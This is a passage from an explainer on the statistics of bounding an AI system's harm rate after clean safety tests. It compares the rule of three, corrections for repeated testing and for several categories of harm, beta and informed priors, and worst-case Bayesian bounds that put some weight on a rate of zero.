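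Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the rule of three is based on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. A report that gives a "95% upper bound" after a clean test should name its method, because even without a prior, the choice can move the bound in the running example from 2.7 to 3.8 in 10,000.

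Tuyl and colleagues also point out that the rule's upper limit of 3 applies to the average number of failures in a second series of the same size. Any one series can have more by chance, so people who extend the rule by treating 3 as the most failures a second series can have are making a common mistake.

A limit on the number of failures in a second series of trials needs no prior either. Suppose two series of 10,000 trials each contain k failures between them. Each failure is equally likely to fall in either series, so the chance that all k fall in the second is about (1/2)^k. The chance of a clean first series followed by four or more failures is therefore at most about 1 in 16, whatever the harm rate. A limit of 3 thus has 93.75% confidence, or only 87.5% if exactly three failures also counts as breaking the limit. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four instead, which has about 97%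 confidence by the same argument.

This correction nearly disappears when the deployment is much larger than the test. With 10,000 test runs and 1,000,000 uses, each failure has a 100 in 101 chance of falling in deployment. The chance that all the failures fall there drops below 5% at 302 failures, so the 95% limit is 301. Multiplying the bound on the rate by a million gives almost the same number, 300.

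### Restarting the count after a failure

Developers who find a harmful output usually fix the system and test again. If they restart the count each time and report only the final clean series, the 5% error rate no longer applies to the whole procedure.

Suppose the fixes don't help, and every version of the system has a harm rate just above 3 in 10,000. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test of 10,000 runs. The chance that at least one version passes is 9.75% after two attempts, 23% after five and 40% after ten. For R attempts, each with a chance α of passing, it is 1 − (1 − α)^R, which is at most R × α and close to it when both α and R are small. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for someone who runs two independent tests and acts on the more favorable one.

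Fixes often lower the harm rate, which makes a false pass less likely. But the final series alone can't show whether the fixes worked or the developer was lucky. Reusing the same prompts makes the problem worse, because patching each failing prompt will eventually produce a clean record even if the harm rate on other prompts never changes.

A developer can allow for restarts by dividing the 5% error allowance among the attempts. With at most five attempts, each gets 1%, and the bound for a clean series rises from 3 to 4.6 in 10,000. If the number of attempts has no limit, the developer can give the first 2.5% and halve the share for each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. A clean series then gives a bound of 3.7 in 10,000 on the first attempt, 4.4 on the second and 5.1 on the third. As Mandap and colleagues point out, the developer has to settle the division before anyone sees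 the results.

Dividing the allowance raises the bound fairly little, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, considers 315 candidate rules for deciding which of a classifier's predictions to accept. Showing that a rule's error rate is at most 5% takes 171 accepted examples without an error, whereas 59 would be enough for a single rule chosen in advance. The calculation adds up the chances that each rule's bound is wrong, so it is valid even though the rules share examples.

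Restarting may not be necessary. If a planned test of 10,000 runs contains one failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the unmodified system's failure rate is 4.7 in 10,000. A developer who can accept that figure could report it along with the failure.

### Several kinds of harm

A similar error can occur when a test covers many kinds of harm. Suppose the judge sorts harmful outputs into 20 categories, and the developer reports a bound of 3 in 10,000 for every category that had no failures. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the categories are independent and their true rates are all just above the bound, there is a 64% chance that at least one reported bound is wrong.

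The usual correction gives each category an error allowance of 5%/20, or 0.25%. The bound for a clean category becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6 in 10,000, and all the reported bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) divides the allowance in the same way among the safety checks for a clinical AI system, to keep the chance of any false pass below a chosen level.

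If the whole test was clean, the developer can get a tighter bound by pooling the categories and counting a run as a failure if it contains any kind of harm. All 10,000 runs are still clean, so the rate of all harms together is at most 3 in 10,000. No category can be more common than all harms together, so the same bound applies to each of the 20. It also applies to kinds of harm that nobody listed, if the judge would have flagged them.

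The larger bound of 6 in 10,000 is for a developer who wants to report on the clean categories even if others contain failures. Pooling would work badly here because 50 failures in one category would raise the bound for all of them. The developer can plan to pool if every category is clean and use the separate bounds otherwise, and the total chance of error stays within 5%. If no category has a rate above 6 in 10,000, the separate bounds can't be wrong, so only the pooled bound can be. If some category has a higher rate, its separate bound would also be wrong after a wholly clean test, so the 5% allowance for the separate bounds already covers that case.

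Adding separate bounds together makes the opposite error and gives a bound that is too high. Twenty bounds of 3 in 10,000 add up to 60 in 10,000, twenty times the pooled bound from the same record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three bounds this way makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

### The most common harm that has not appeared

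When a test has turned up some kinds of harm but not others, a developer may want to know how common the missing ones could be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies the highest rate among the categories that have not appeared. A bound on that rate covers every unseen category at once.

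If there are M possible categories, the simple bound is ln(M/α)/n, the same correction as before. This is 6 in 10,000 for 20 categories and 9.9 in 10,000 for 1,000. Correcting only for the missing categories would give a smaller bound, but it can be wrong more than 5% of the time because the set of categories counted depends on the data.

Colombi and colleagues give a valid way to get part of this saving. They replace M with a sum over categories, where a category seen in a fraction f of the runs contributes (1 − f)^b, and b can be the natural logarithm of n. An unseen category contributes 1, and a very common one contributes almost 0. They also prove that, apart from constant factors, no method that works for all possible rates can improve on ln(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen categories.

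The saving is probably small for rare harms. With 10,000 runs, b is about 9.2, so a category that appeared in 1% of runs still counts as 0.91 of an unseen one. If no harm appeared, every category counts as 1 and there is no saving.

The result also applies when the number of categories is unknown. Painsky had already found a bound for this situation when each trial falls into exactly one category, with "harmless" as one of them. For 10,000 trials, the bound is about 9.9 in 10,000 however many categories there are. A single bound can cover any number of categories because the rates must add up to 1, which limits how many categories can have a substantial rate.

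Colombi and colleagues allow one trial to show several categories, so the rates can add up to more than 1. They prove that no bound based only on n and α can then be valid. For any proposed bound, there could be so many categories with rates just above it that at least one would probably be missing by chance. Their bound therefore also uses the average number of categories seen per trial. For large n, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n − ln ln n)/n, and they prove that no valid bound can shrink faster.

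They recommend testing until the bound falls below the highest acceptable rate for an unseen category. In their simulations, this rule kept the risk of error at the intended level. But their theorems apply to a fixed number of trials, and a tester who checks a data-dependent bound after every trial has many chances to stop when it is misleadingly low. The theorems alone therefore don't guarantee 95% confidence when testing stops under this rule.

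## Choose a prior spread over possible rates

To calculate the probability that a system with a clean record has a low harm rate, an assessor needs a prior. Bayes' rule took only a few lines of arithmetic when there were two candidate rates. But a real harm rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve over that whole range, and the assessor multiplies it by the likelihood at every point.

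### How clean runs update a beta prior

Beta priors make this multiplication easy. Apart from a constant factor, the density of a Beta(a,b) prior times the likelihood of n clean runs is:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) × (1 − p)^n = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

This is another beta distribution with *b* + *n* in place of *b*, so the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. The *n* clean runs raise the count of clean trials from *b* to *b* + *n* and leave *a* unchanged.

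The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n). This is also the predictive probability that the next trial is harmful. The 95% credible bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. When n is much larger than b, the bound is close to c/n, where c depends only on a and is 3.00 for a = 1 and 1.92 for a = 1/2.

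### What the standard priors give after 10,000 clean runs

The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same density. Thomas Bayes argued for it in a paper published in 1763, and Laplace used it in 1774. The textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* says Bayes seems to have had doubts about it. After n clean runs, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), as given by Laplace's rule of succession. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from assuming near-ignorance about the rate but doesn't justify that assumption.

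The statistician R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that a prior can be uniform on one scale but not on another, as Agresti recounts in lecture slides. Someone who knows nothing about the harm rate p also knows nothing about its logarithm, but a uniform prior on p gives different answers from a uniform prior on log p. The prior uniform in p makes a rate between 10% and 100% ten times as probable as one between 1% and 10%, while the prior uniform in log p makes them equally probable.

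Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whatever scale is used to express the rate. It sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish a rate from nearby rates. For independent trials, the rule gives Beta(1/2,1/2), which puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After n clean runs, the posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's value.

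The Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), has a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It is attractive because the posterior mean always equals the observed failure rate. But after n clean runs the posterior density would be proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1)/p, and the area under this curve is infinite, so the assessor can't turn it into probabilities. Near zero, each tenfold range of rates, such as 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, adds about 2.3 to the area, and there are infinitely many such ranges. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, finds the same problem when a radiation detector records no counts, and rejects the corresponding prior for that case.

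One fix is to set a lowest possible rate. A prior uniform in log p between 1 in a billion and 1 gives each of the nine tenfold ranges a probability of 1/9. Above the cutoff, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^n/p. For n = 10,000, the area under that curve is close to ln(10^9) − ln(n) − 0.577, or 10.9. The area under (1 − p)^n is 1/(n + 1), and dividing this by 10.9 gives a posterior mean of about 1 in 109,000.

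Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(1/3,1/3) as another default. With this prior, when a test contains some failures and some clean runs, the true rate is about equally likely to be above or below the observed rate. Kerman does not claim this balance for a test with only clean runs, where the observed rate is zero and the true rate can't be below it.

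| Prior | Chance before the test that p is below 1 in 10,000 | Chance after 10,000 clean runs | Posterior mean | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.01% | 63% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.6% | 84% | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Kerman's Beta(1/3,1/3) | 2.6% | 90% | 0.33 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Uniform in log p, from 1 in a billion to 1 | 56% | 98% | 0.09 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
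| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | none | none | none | none |

The posterior means imply 100 expected failures over the million uses under the uniform prior and about 9 under the log-uniform prior. Both assessors saw the same record and calculated correctly, so the difference comes from their priors.

The log-uniform answer also depends on the lowest rate the prior allows, and that cutoff is hard to justify. If the cutoff is 1 in a million instead of 1 in a billion, the bound doubles to about 1.05 in 10,000. If it is 1 in a trillion, the bound falls to 0.3 in 10,000. Moving the cutoff toward zero moves the bound toward zero too, so the Haldane prior's problem remains in a milder form.

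Semkow prefers a maximum-entropy prior, which for a single measurement gives a mean rate half that from the uniform prior. Its density falls exponentially, and Semkow sets its average so that the analyst expects one event in a measurement as long as the one actually made. For a series of trials, this is roughly a Beta(1,n) prior, which gives a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 here. This prior is a poor choice for a safety test because it in effect counts the 10,000 clean runs twice, and a tester who planned a longer test would start out more optimistic for that reason alone.

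The smaller upper bounds in the table are not confidence bounds. A system whose harm rate equaled a confidence bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time, but one at the Jeffreys bound of 1.9 in 10,000 would pass about 15% of the time, and one at the log-uniform bound would pass about 60% of the time.

### Why more clean runs do not settle the disagreement

People often expect that enough data will make the choice of prior unimportant. For a clean record this is true of the absolute difference between two answers, but not of their ratio. For the priors Beta(a₁,b₁) and Beta(a₂,b₂), the ratio of the posterior means is:

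(a₁/a₂) × (a₂ + b₂ + n)/(a₁ + b₁ + n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the ratio approaches a₁/a₂. After 10 clean runs, the uniform prior gives a mean of 8.3% and the Jeffreys prior gives 4.5%, so the ratio is 1.83. After 10,000 clean runs, the ratio is 1.9998, and the gap between the two means has shrunk from 3.8 percentage points to 0.005. The ratio of the bounds also approaches a fixed value, about 1.56 (3.00/1.92) for these two priors.

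This is because a clean record rules out high rates but barely distinguishes among low ones. After n clean runs, the posterior keeps the prior's shape at rates well below 1/n. Near zero, a beta prior's density is proportional to p^(a−1), which has the same shape at every scale. Ten times as many clean runs narrow the range of plausible rates to a tenth of its width, but within that range the two priors differ in the same proportions as before. Kerman notes that the prior's effect persists at all sample sizes and is most noticeable for rare events.

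The ratio of uses to trials matters because deployments tend to be much larger than tests. If the developer runs 100,000 clean trials instead of 10,000, but serves 10 million uses instead of 1 million, the uniform prior still gives an expected 100 failures and the Jeffreys prior still gives 50.

The log-uniform prior behaves differently because it excludes rates below 1 in a billion. The mean under the uniform prior is about 15 times as high as under the log-uniform prior after 100 clean runs, 11 times after 10,000, and 6 times after a million. After about 430 million, the log-uniform prior gives the higher mean, because its mean can't fall below 1 in a billion while the uniform prior's mean can. No practical test of a language model is likely to include that many runs.

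### How failures end the disagreement

If k of the n trials are harmful, the likelihood gains a factor of p^k and the posterior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is (k + a)/(n + a + b). Once k is much larger than a, the value of a hardly matters.

A single failure in 10,000 runs brings the estimates much closer together. The posterior mean becomes 2.0 in 10,000 under the uniform prior, 1.5 under the Jeffreys prior and 1.0 under the log-uniform prior, so the highest estimate is twice the lowest instead of 11 times. Even the Haldane prior works, giving a mean of exactly 1 in 10,000. With ten failures, the means range only from 10 to 11 in 10,000.

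The first failure raises the estimated rate most under priors that favor very low rates. It doubles the mean under the uniform prior, triples it under the Jeffreys prior and multiplies it by 11 under the log-uniform prior. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* shows that one failure still leaves a wide range of plausible rates under the Jeffreys prior. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1/n to 4.7/n, so its upper end is more than 40 times its lower end.

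With more failures, the standard priors give nearly the same estimate. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) reports similar results under the uniform and Jeffreys priors for data that ended with a count of 44 out of 100. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the example of a medical test with 100 false positives in 1.3 million uses, after which any reasonable prior would lead to nearly the same estimate. It adds that gathering that much experience may take a long time when the event is rare. A developer of a safe system may never gather that much before release.

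### Arguments for and against the uniform prior

If an assessor must use a default, the uniform prior has the most support among people who have studied records without failures. *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) examines the case of zero events. Kerman reports that Tuyl and colleagues criticized beta priors with either parameter below 1 because, in their examples, the prior seemed to influence the posterior too much. When a is below 1, the prior density rises without limit as p approaches zero. The assessor therefore favors very low rates before seeing any data, and a clean record strengthens that preference.

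In their 2009 paper, Tuyl and colleagues add that the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner are the only common defaults that agree with the rule of three. The uniform prior also agrees with a prior-free method for predicting how many failures a second series will contain. After 10,000 clean runs, it gives a probability of about 1 in 16 for four or more failures in the next 10,000, which matches the prior-free limit. Tuyl (2013), in *Can we please agree on this interval for the binomial parameter?*, concludes that the uniform prior is better than the Jeffreys prior for letting the data "speak for themselves". Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, extends the defense to trials with several possible outcomes, some of which were never observed.

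Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, support the uniform prior for a different reason. They consider the safety of pipeline joints that have never failed, and judge methods by how often their intervals contain the true rate, averaged over all rates from 0 to 1. By this standard, intervals based on the uniform prior have exactly the stated coverage, and can also be the shortest. But the average weights all rates equally, including those above 50%, so it already assumes the uniform prior. Kerman makes a similar objection about clinical trials, where low rates are much more common than a uniform distribution implies.

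Critics say the uniform prior is too pessimistic about rare events. Quigley and Revie argue in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (2011) that it pulls the estimate toward the prior's mean of 1/2. They propose an estimate of about 1/(2.5n), which is 0.4 in 10,000 in the running example. Winkler and colleagues object that symmetric priors, such as the uniform and Jeffreys priors, assign a 50% chance to rates above 1/2, which is absurd for most rare events.

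That objection is correct about the prior but barely changes the answer after a long test. A prior uniform between 0 and 1 in 100 gives practically the same mean and bound after 10,000 clean runs, because the test has ruled out higher rates. The uniform prior gives a high answer because it is flat near zero. An assessor who uses it must believe that the harm rate is only a tenth as likely to be below 1 in 100,000 as below 1 in 10,000. Someone who finds that too pessimistic needs a reason for giving more probability to very low rates.

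The uniform prior is a sensible default for an assessor who needs a bound and has no reason to choose another prior, because the result nearly coincides with the confidence bound. However, it poorly describes what most developers believe about a system they have trained to be safe. Whether any default is uniquely correct is a philosophical question that can't be settled with the numbers here.

### What an informed prior adds

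Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should base the prior on what they know. They return to the new contrast agent, for which the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.8% after 167 patients had no serious reaction.

Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, so the prior mean is 0.15%. The doctor is also 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. After 167 clean cases, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96), with a mean of 0.022% and a 95% bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. They also try priors with the same mean but strengths (a + b) from 1 to 5,000, and the bound never exceeds 0.4%.

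The general lesson is more reliable than the figure of 0.11%. Kerman applied the same method to a similar example with 2 adverse events in 1,400 patients, and found that two quite different beta priors had the required mean and 95% point. For the contrast agent, a prior of about Beta(0.224, 149) also has a mean of 0.15% and a 95% point of 0.75%, but it gives a bound of 0.35% after the 167 clean cases, about three times as high.

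The two priors put different amounts of probability on very low risks. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives a 50% chance that the risk of a serious reaction is below roughly 1 in a billion, which few doctors would accept. The other prior's median is about 2 in 10,000. An analyst who fits a prior to a mean and an upper limit should therefore also check its median, because after a clean record the result depends heavily on the prior's shape at low risks.

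In the newborn screening case, the informed prior was Beta(1, 999), whose mean is a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The correct negatives updated it to Beta(1, 13,999). With the mean of that distribution as the false-positive rate, the baby had a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. With the higher, "conservative" rate from the rule of three, the chance was only 1.8%, because a positive result is weaker evidence of the disorder when false positives are more common.

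Smith and colleagues show how much this figure depended on the prior. A more confident prior with the same mean of 1 in 1,000 led to a posterior mean of 1 in 2,300, which would make the probability of the disorder about 0.9%. A more optimistic and less certain prior led to 1 in 30,000, which would make it about 11%. The baby was healthy, but one outcome can't show which prior was best. The case is better evidence against using an upper bound in a later calculation than it is for the exact figure of 5.3%.

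An AI developer has to make the same calculation when a judge program flags an output for the first time after thousands of clean runs. The probability that the output is harmful depends on the judge's false-alarm rate, and assuming that rate is high would make the flag too easy to dismiss.

### Where a prior for an AI system could come from

For a new medical test, Smith and colleagues recommend asking the people who know it best before the screening program begins. Their answers should reflect how the test works, how it performed in the laboratory, experience with similar tests and the chance of human error. If the experts disagree, the analyst can report the results under each prior, and the disagreement may not matter if every prior leads to the same decision. An AI developer could ask engineers and safety testers similar questions about the harm rate before testing starts.

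Quigley and Revie point out that experts who already know the data can't supply a prior to be updated with that data, because they would count the same evidence twice. In the screening case, nobody had formally assessed a prior before the program began, so Smith and colleagues had to construct one later from conversations with the test's developers. Quigley and Revie also doubt that people can meaningfully judge very small probabilities. Few engineers could say whether 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million is the better guess for a type of harm they have never seen.

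An assessor can make it easier to choose a prior by working backward from the decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking experts only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. Suppose the developer will release the system if the predictive probability of harm on the next run is below 1 in 50,000. With a Beta(a,1) prior, 10,000 clean runs meet this condition only if a is below about 0.2, so Beta(0.2,1) is the borderline prior. Under this prior, the probability that the harm rate is below x is x^0.2, which is 16% for 1 in 10,000 and 10% for 1 in 100,000. The assessor can then ask whether the experts would have given such low rates at least that much probability before the test.

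Past systems could help answer that question. If a developer had reliable harm rates for 40 comparable systems, and four of them were below 1 in 100,000, the 10% figure would have some support. The 40 would need to include systems that failed their tests, since a list of only released systems would make low rates look more common than they are. Measuring rates that low would also take extensive monitoring during deployment.

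When the earlier records are too small to give a reliable rate for each system, the developer can pool them in a hierarchical model. The analyst treats each system's harm rate as a draw from a shared distribution, such as a beta distribution with unknown a and b, estimates that distribution from all the failure counts together, and uses it as the prior for the next system. Analysts of nuclear plants use such models, and Breitung and Maes recommend sharing evidence across pipeline sites in a similar way. For AI systems, the analyst could also pool records from several categories of harm in the same model, if the categories are similar enough.

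Pooling works only if some of the records contain failures. If every earlier system also had a clean record, the pooled data would show that harm rates are generally low but give little information about how low, and the estimate would again depend on the analyst's assumptions about a.

### How a change of model weakens the prior

Suppose the developer had already run the previous version of the system 90,000 times without a failure. Starting from a uniform prior and counting those runs in full gives a Beta(1, 90,001) prior for the new version. After 10,000 clean runs of the new version, the bound falls to 0.3 in 10,000, a tenth of the bound from those 10,000 runs alone. But this assumes the two versions have the same harm rate, and new training can introduce failures the old version never had.

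Kerman recommends giving earlier data less than full weight to allow for differences between trials. The bound is 0.54 in 10,000 if each old run counts as half a run, and 1.6 in 10,000 if it counts as a tenth. We can't determine the right weight from the clean records, because they are compatible with the two versions having the same very low rate and also with the new version's rate being several times higher.

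Giving the old runs a fixed weight can also make the estimate too low if the new version does fail. With three failures in the 10,000 new runs and full weight on the old ones, the posterior mean is only 0.4 in 10,000, although the new version's observed rate is 3 in 10,000. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi call such priors "dogmatic" in their work on clinical trials. They recommend priors with heavier tails, which lose influence when they conflict with the new data.

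Mixing two priors is a simple way to get a similar effect. Suppose the developer gives an 80% chance that the new version resembles the old one, with prior Beta(1, 90,001), and a 20% chance that it doesn't, with the vaguer prior Beta(1, 999). After three failures in 10,000 runs, the probability that the versions are alike falls to about 5%, and the posterior mean is 3.5 in 10,000. After a clean test, that probability rises to about 98%, and the bound is 0.34 in 10,000, close to the 0.3 in 10,000 from giving the old runs full weight.

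The low bound depends on the 80% probability that the versions are alike. If the developer puts that probability at only 50%, the bound after a clean test is about 0.6 in 10,000. A developer who wants to count earlier testing as evidence therefore has to justify the probability, for example by showing how often harm rates stayed similar across past updates.

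## Give some weight to a rate of zero and take the worst case

A beta prior cannot represent the belief that a system might never produce a harmful output. It spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the probability that the harm rate is exactly zero is zero. Any rate above zero will cause a failure if use continues for long enough. An assessor who starts from a beta prior is therefore certain that the system will eventually fail, and remains certain however many test runs are clean.

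After n clean runs, the uniform prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials are also clean. In the running example, that chance is 50% for the next 10,000 trials, 1% for the million uses and 0.001% for a billion. Under a general Beta(a,b) prior, the chance is roughly (n/(n + m))^a when n is large, which also shrinks toward zero as m grows. The Jeffreys prior, for instance, gives about 10% for the million uses. By the same arithmetic, some systems of inductive logic give universal laws a probability of zero.

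### Adding a prior weight on zero

An assessor who thinks the system may never fail can assign prior probability P to a harm rate of exactly zero and spread the remaining 1 − P over higher rates. Engineers who assess safety-critical software call P the probability of perfection, or of fault-freeness. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) use "perfection" to mean only that the software will never fail in a specific operating environment.

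Believing that the harm rate may be exactly zero is useful for long deployments. To be 99% sure that a million uses will all be clean, a developer would need to know that the rate is no more than about 1 in 100 million. A developer who is 99% sure that the rate is zero can be 99% sure that any number of uses will all be clean.

A system with a harm rate of zero always passes the test. Let L be the average chance of a clean record over the rates above zero. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight on zero is:

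P / (P + (1 − P) × L)

Suppose P is 0.5 and the other half of the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. After 10,000 clean runs, L is 1/10,001 and the weight on zero rises to 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 of the probability is spread over rates with a mean of about 1 in 10,000, so the predictive probability of harm on the next trial is about 1 in 100 million. The 95% credible bound is zero because more than 95% of the posterior probability is on a rate of zero.

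Now suppose the assessor believes the rate is either zero or 1 in 100,000. L is then 0.905, so the weight on zero rises only from 0.5 to 0.525. The predictive probability of harm is about 1 in 210,000. The chance of at least one harmful output in the million uses is about 47.5%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 when the other half of the prior was uniform. Raising the weight on zero to 0.95 would take about 294,000 clean runs.

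Both cases have the same record and the same P, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the rest of the prior. Clean runs raise the weight on zero only by making nonzero rates less plausible, and they barely affect rates well below 1/n. If the rest of the prior is uniform, almost all of its probability is on rates high enough to have shown up in 10,000 runs.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the pessimism of a uniform remainder "deceptive". Spreading the probability not placed on zero evenly over all possible failure rates looks cautious, because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. But a system that bad would fail almost immediately, so even a short clean record makes the assessor confident that the system is perfect.

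Zhao and colleagues calculated how little a clean record can add to P, the weight on a rate of zero. Their assessor starts with P = 0.5 and a 1% chance that the rate is above 1 in 1,000, which leaves 49% for rates between zero and 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, that 49% is on rates so close to zero that no test could detect them. P is then only 0.505 after 10,000 clean runs, and more testing can't raise it further.

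They consider that prior unreasonable because few assessors would assign a lump of probability to one particular nonzero rate. When they allowed only single-peaked beta curves for the nonzero rates, the lowest weight on zero they found by numerical search was 0.78 after 10,000 clean runs and 0.96 after 100,000. They could not prove that no such curve gives a lower weight.

### Finding the worst prior

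Most assessors could defend a few statements about the harm rate but not a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this case, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst answer any of those priors gives.

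Strigini and Povyakalo apply the method to an assessor who states only P, the probability that the rate is zero. They prove that the prior giving the lowest probability of future clean runs puts probability P on a rate of zero and 1 − P on a single higher rate, q.

A single nonzero rate is worse than a spread of rates because passing a test selects the safer systems from a spread. For example, an equal mix of systems with rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 has an average 64% chance of passing a test of 10,000 runs. A single rate of about 1 in 22,000 gives the same chance, so replacing the mix with that rate leaves the posterior weight on zero unchanged. But most of the systems in the mix that pass are the safer ones, so those that pass have an average 75% chance of passing a second test of the same length. With the single rate, the chance of passing again is still 64%. Strigini and Povyakalo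 use Hölder's inequality to prove that a single rate is worse in this way than any spread of rates.

We still have to find the worst value of q. It lies somewhere between the extremes, because a few clean runs almost rule out a q close to 1, and a q close to zero causes hardly any failures.

For the next trial, the predictive probability of harm is:

(1 − P) × q × (1 − q)^n / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n]

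Let x = nq and k = P/(1 − P). For small q, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−x), and the expression becomes:

(1/n) × x/(1 + k × e^x)

This reaches its maximum, (x − 1)/n, when k × (x − 1) × e^x = 1. For P = 0.5, x is about 1.28, so the worst-case probability of harm on the next trial is 0.28/n, or about 1 in 36,000 in the running example. For P = 0.9, x is about 1.04 and the result is 0.04/n, or about 1 in 250,000. The result for P = 0.5 is about 2,800 times as high as the figure from the same P with a uniform remainder.

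An assessor can also ask for the chance that a second period as long as the test will be clean. If s = (1 − q)^n, this chance is:

[P + (1 − P) × s²] / [P + (1 − P) × s]

For P = 0.5 the lowest value is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, at s = √2 − 1. For P = 0.9 it is about 0.97. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety-critical system in a car model. If the fleet has gone a year without a failure, the worst-case chance of a second failure-free year is above 80% for P = 0.5 and above 95% for P = 0.9.

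The guarantee weakens as the future period grows. For the million uses, 100 times the number of test runs, the worst-case chance of no harmful output is 52% for P = 0.5 and 90.5% for P = 0.9. Both are barely above P, so the clean runs add almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

One response is to extend the deployment in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. Tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. The regulator initially needs confidence only for roughly the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and a clean record from those months then supports a longer prediction for a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later, formal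 version called "confidence bootstrapping". In the running example with P = 0.5, the worst-case chance that the next 10,000 uses are clean rises from 83% after 10,000 clean runs to 97% after 100,000. The developer can count deployed uses this way only if a judge checks them as carefully as the test runs.

### Each question has its own worst prior

The table compares the worst-case answers for three values of P with the answers from a uniform prior that puts no weight on zero. All are for 10,000 clean runs.

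| Prior | Chance of harm on the next trial | 95% credible bound | Chance that the next 10,000 uses are clean | Chance that the next 1,000,000 uses are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no weight on zero | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 50% | 1.0% |
| P = 0.1, worst case | 1.1 in 10,000 | 5.1 in 10,000 | 48% | 10.7% |
| P = 0.5, worst case | 0.28 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 | 83% | 51.6% |
| P = 0.9, worst case | 0.04 in 10,000 | 0.75 in 10,000 | 97% | 90.5% |

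The credible bounds follow from a result in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). For any bound B, the worst prior puts all the probability not assigned to a rate of zero just above B. Setting the posterior probability of that rate to 5% gives a bound of about ln(19 × (1 − P)/P)/n, where P is the prior probability that the rate is zero and n is the number of test runs. A P of 50% lowers the bound only from 3.0 to 2.9 in 10,000. An assessor who wants a substantially lower bound has to justify a P well above 50%. If P is 95% or more, the bound is zero before any testing, so the result depends entirely on the evidence for P.

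The worst value of q differs from column to column. For P = 0.5, it is 1.28 in 10,000 for the next trial, 0.88 in 10,000 for the next 10,000 uses, and about 0.05 in 10,000 for the million uses. The worst rate is lower for predictions over more uses because the test can't rule out a low rate, and a large deployment gives that rate many chances to cause a failure.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is worst for one question can be optimistic for another. For example, an assessor who uses the worst prior for the next trial to calculate the chance that the million uses will all be clean gets 78%, but the true worst case is 52%. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of error when they used the worst prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in an upper bound, and when they did the reverse.

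Bishop and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of treating the worst-case chance of harm on one trial as the known rate and calculating the chance of a clean deployment from it. In the running example with P = 0.5, this gives almost no chance that the million uses will be clean. This time the result is too pessimistic, because the calculation ignores the possibility that the rate is zero.

### Stating other beliefs

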